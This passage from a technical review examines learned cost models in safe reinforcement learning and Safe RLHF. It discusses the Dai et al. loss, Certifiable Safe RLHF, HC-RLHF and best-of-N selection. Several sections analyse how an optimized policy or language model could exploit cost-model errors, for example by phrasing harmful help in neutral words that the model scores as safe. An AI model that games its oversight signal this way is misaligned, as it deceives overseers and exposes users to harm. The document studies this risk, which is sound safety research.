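TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all eight tasks and on four others. The agent that had access to the true cost averaged more than 25 on three of the eight. TraCeS earned 79% to 99% of that agent's reward on seven tasks, and 54% more than that agent on Hopper.

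These are average costs, so they do not show how many trajectories exceeded the limit. On Walker2d, where the average was 24.1, a substantial share may have been unsafe, although the target was for 90% of trajectories to be safe. Comparing the unsafe share with the network's false-safe rate on ordinary test trajectories would show whether the policy exploited the network's errors.

The simpler model's result on Hopper looks more like exploitation, because the model also started at about 95% accuracy but the true cost reached 11 times the limit. The result could have other causes, though. Adding the same amount to the estimated budget and to a trajectory's estimated cost leaves the prediction unchanged, so the labels do not fully determine either number. The constraint as printed also compares a discounted cost with a budget learned from undiscounted totals. If the code does the same with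 $\gamma=0.99$, a cost spread evenly over 1,000 steps would shrink by 90%. The Hopper results also varied widely between runs.

Low and Kumar also found that the predicted cost was typically highest in the five steps after the total cost passed the limit of 25, and low where the agent incurred no cost. The network thus predicts higher costs for steps around the crossing than for equally costly steps before it, a natural result of labels that change only when the total crosses the limit.

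On the eight tasks in the table, TraCeS needed an average of 2,749 to 5,830 labelled trajectories, depending on the task. A script labelled them using the true rule. People would take much longer to label them and would sometimes disagree, so the results do not show how well the method works with human labels.

### The cost model in Safe RLHF

Cost functions are learned from human labels mainly in work on language models. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark chatbot answers as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The workers then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harm labels and harmlessness rankings.

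For a pair in which answer $y_w$ is more harmful than answer $y_l$, the cost model minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one. The ranking term, $-\log\sigma(C(y_w)-C(y_l))$, gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The two label terms push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below, so that zero marks the boundary.

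Dai and colleagues would ideally require a cost of at most zero for every answer. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, they constrain the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[R(y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi[C(y)]+d\le 0,$$

where a higher $d$ makes the constraint stricter. Very low costs can therefore offset high ones. With $d=0$, if 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8. The policy satisfies the constraint although one answer in ten is harmful.

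The Lagrange multiplier follows a moving average of the cost model's scores. A separate KL divergence penalty keeps the policy close to the model that the round started from, which limits how far the policy can move from the answers the cost model was trained on.

### Three rounds of new labels

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds. In each round they generated answers with the latest model, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and optimized the language model. From the second round on, they also added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

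The cost models were much less accurate at ranking answers than at classifying them.

| Round | Correct rankings on test data | Correct harm labels on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

The drop in correct harm labels after the first round might be a sign of exploitation. The second round's answers came from a model already optimized against the first cost model, so more of them may have been hard to classify. But the prompts were also harder, and each row describes a new cost model on new test data. A clearer test would apply the first round's cost model to the second round's labelled answers and count the harmful ones it accepts. Dai and colleagues released the data and training code from all three rounds, so other researchers could run this test.

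The published figures allow only a rough comparison of error before and after optimization, because the evaluation prompts differed from the test data. The third cost model misclassified 14.1% of its test answers. If half of these errors were false-safe, at least 7% of the test answers it accepted were harmful. After optimization, 2.45% of all answers were harmful. If the cost model accepted at least half of all the answers, at most 4.9% of the accepted ones were harmful. A similar cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, placed most of the final model's answers below zero, which supports the second assumption. On these assumptions, optimization did not raise the false-safe rate.

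The human labels are an imperfect standard. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only 66.5% of the time. They also labelled both the training data and the final answers, so any harm they tended to miss would go unlabelled in both.

### Rankings, labels and keywords

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the ranking term can push the costs of harmless answers above zero. A set of $k$ answers gives $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ harm labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels.

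Suppose five harmless answers all have a score of zero at the start of training. The most harmful of the five is in four comparisons, and the gradient of each pushes its score up by 0.5, for a total of 2. If its label counts only once, it pushes the score down by just 0.5, so the score rises above zero.

However, the loss that Dai and colleagues print includes both answers' labels with every comparison. This answer's label therefore counts four times and pushes its score down by 2, which exactly cancels the upward push. As the other four scores fall, the upward push weakens and this score falls below zero too. More generally, each comparison pushes the highest-scoring harmless answer up by at most 0.5, while the label included with that comparison pushes it down by more than 0.5 whenever its score is positive. So if the labels and rankings are consistent and the model can give each answer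 its own score, no harmless answer scores above zero at the minimum of the printed loss. The objection holds if the training code counts each label once, or if the cost model uses rankings without labels.

The paper's other criticism is that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer advises calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model gave this answer a cost of 0.80 and classified it as unsafe, while the paper's own cost model gave it 0.05. The Safe RLHF model also gave a cost of 0.70 to a refusal to help obtain government data, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

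Both examples are false alarms. According to the paper, harmful answers that avoid the flagged words can also go undetected, and these are the errors that optimization could exploit. A language model could learn to give the same harmful help in neutral words. Selected examples do not show how often this happens.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a classifier trained only on harm labels. The classifier agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, and human evaluators preferred the resulting language model in about 60% of comparisons. The method also replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so the improvement may not come from the classifier alone. The paper proves that a large enough penalty keeps any excess over the limit small, but this bounds the average learned cost, not true harm.

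Dai and colleagues had reported the opposite about classifiers. When they used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, training reduced harm much less than with their combined cost model, as judged by GPT-4. The scale of the scores may explain part of the disagreement. A raw output has no upper or lower limit, whereas the newer classifier returns a number between 0 and 1. On that scale, an average cost of 0.05 means at most 10% of answers can score above 0.5, so extremely low scores cannot offset many high ones. Neither paper tests this explanation.

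### A guarantee about learned cost

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. It trains the language model under a stricter constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the cost to its average. It then generates answers to the $m$ test prompts, scores them with the cost model and calculates the upper bound

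$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's $t$ distribution. The method returns the language model only if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose 4,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. For $\delta=0.1$, the bound is $-0.2+1.28\times5/63.2=-0.10$, so the model passes because the bound is below the limit of zero.

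HC-RLHF guarantees a probability of at most $\delta$ that it returns a model whose expected learned cost is above the limit, assuming that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Testing on new prompts protects against overfitting to the training prompts, but the test uses the same cost model that guided the optimization. If the language model has learned to give harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, the test won't detect them. Manoharan's random checks of power line outages did not have this weakness, because they used the full power flow calculation.

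The limit of zero is also less meaningful than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model with the ranking term alone. This term depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless answers. For example, subtracting 5 from every score leaves the loss unchanged but turns an average cost of 3 into −2.

In 30 trials with a small language model and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose learned cost exceeded the limit. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. GPT-4 provided a more independent judgement by comparing HC-RLHF's and Safe RLHF's answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties. This is borderline evidence of an improvement, and the comparison does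 not measure how many answers were harmful.

Human labels could provide a guarantee about harm as people judge it. If people check 230 randomly chosen answers from the finished model and find none harmful, they can be 90% confident that less than 1% of its answers are harmful. This holds however the model was trained, as long as future prompts resemble those used in the check.

### Measuring overoptimization of a cost model

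Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply a learned cost without retraining the language model. In one version, the model generates $N$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest value of

$$R(y)-\lambda C(y).$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ using a small set of calibration prompts. In their theoretical model, the expected learned cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a simple search finds the value that just meets the limit. Of the methods they tested that leave the language model unchanged, choosing the best of $N$ answers gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, nearly matching methods that retrain it. Calculating $\lambda$ does not correct errors in the cost model.

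This setup would make overoptimization of a cost model fairly easy to measure, because $N$ sets how many answers the method searches. Researchers could select the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 answers and have people label the selected ones. If the search exploited errors in the cost model, the share of harmful answers among those with an acceptable learned cost would rise with $N$. Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on reward models, using a larger model instead of human labelers.

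None of the language-model results described here includes such a curve, or one that plots human-judged harm against training steps or KL divergence. Dai and colleagues plot the average cost and the multiplier during their first round, but both depend on the learned cost model. Their human evaluations compare language models from different rounds, and each round had a new cost model, so these comparisons do not show what happens when optimization continues against the same cost model.

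The analogy with reward models is based on how researchers build the two kinds of model rather than on a measured curve. In Safe RLHF, both models start from the same pretrained network, learn from comparisons of the same answers and supply training signals to the same reinforcement learning algorithm. But the cost model also learns from harm labels, and the pressure to lower its score eases once the constraint is met. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured for reward models may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly, or whether, true harm would rise.
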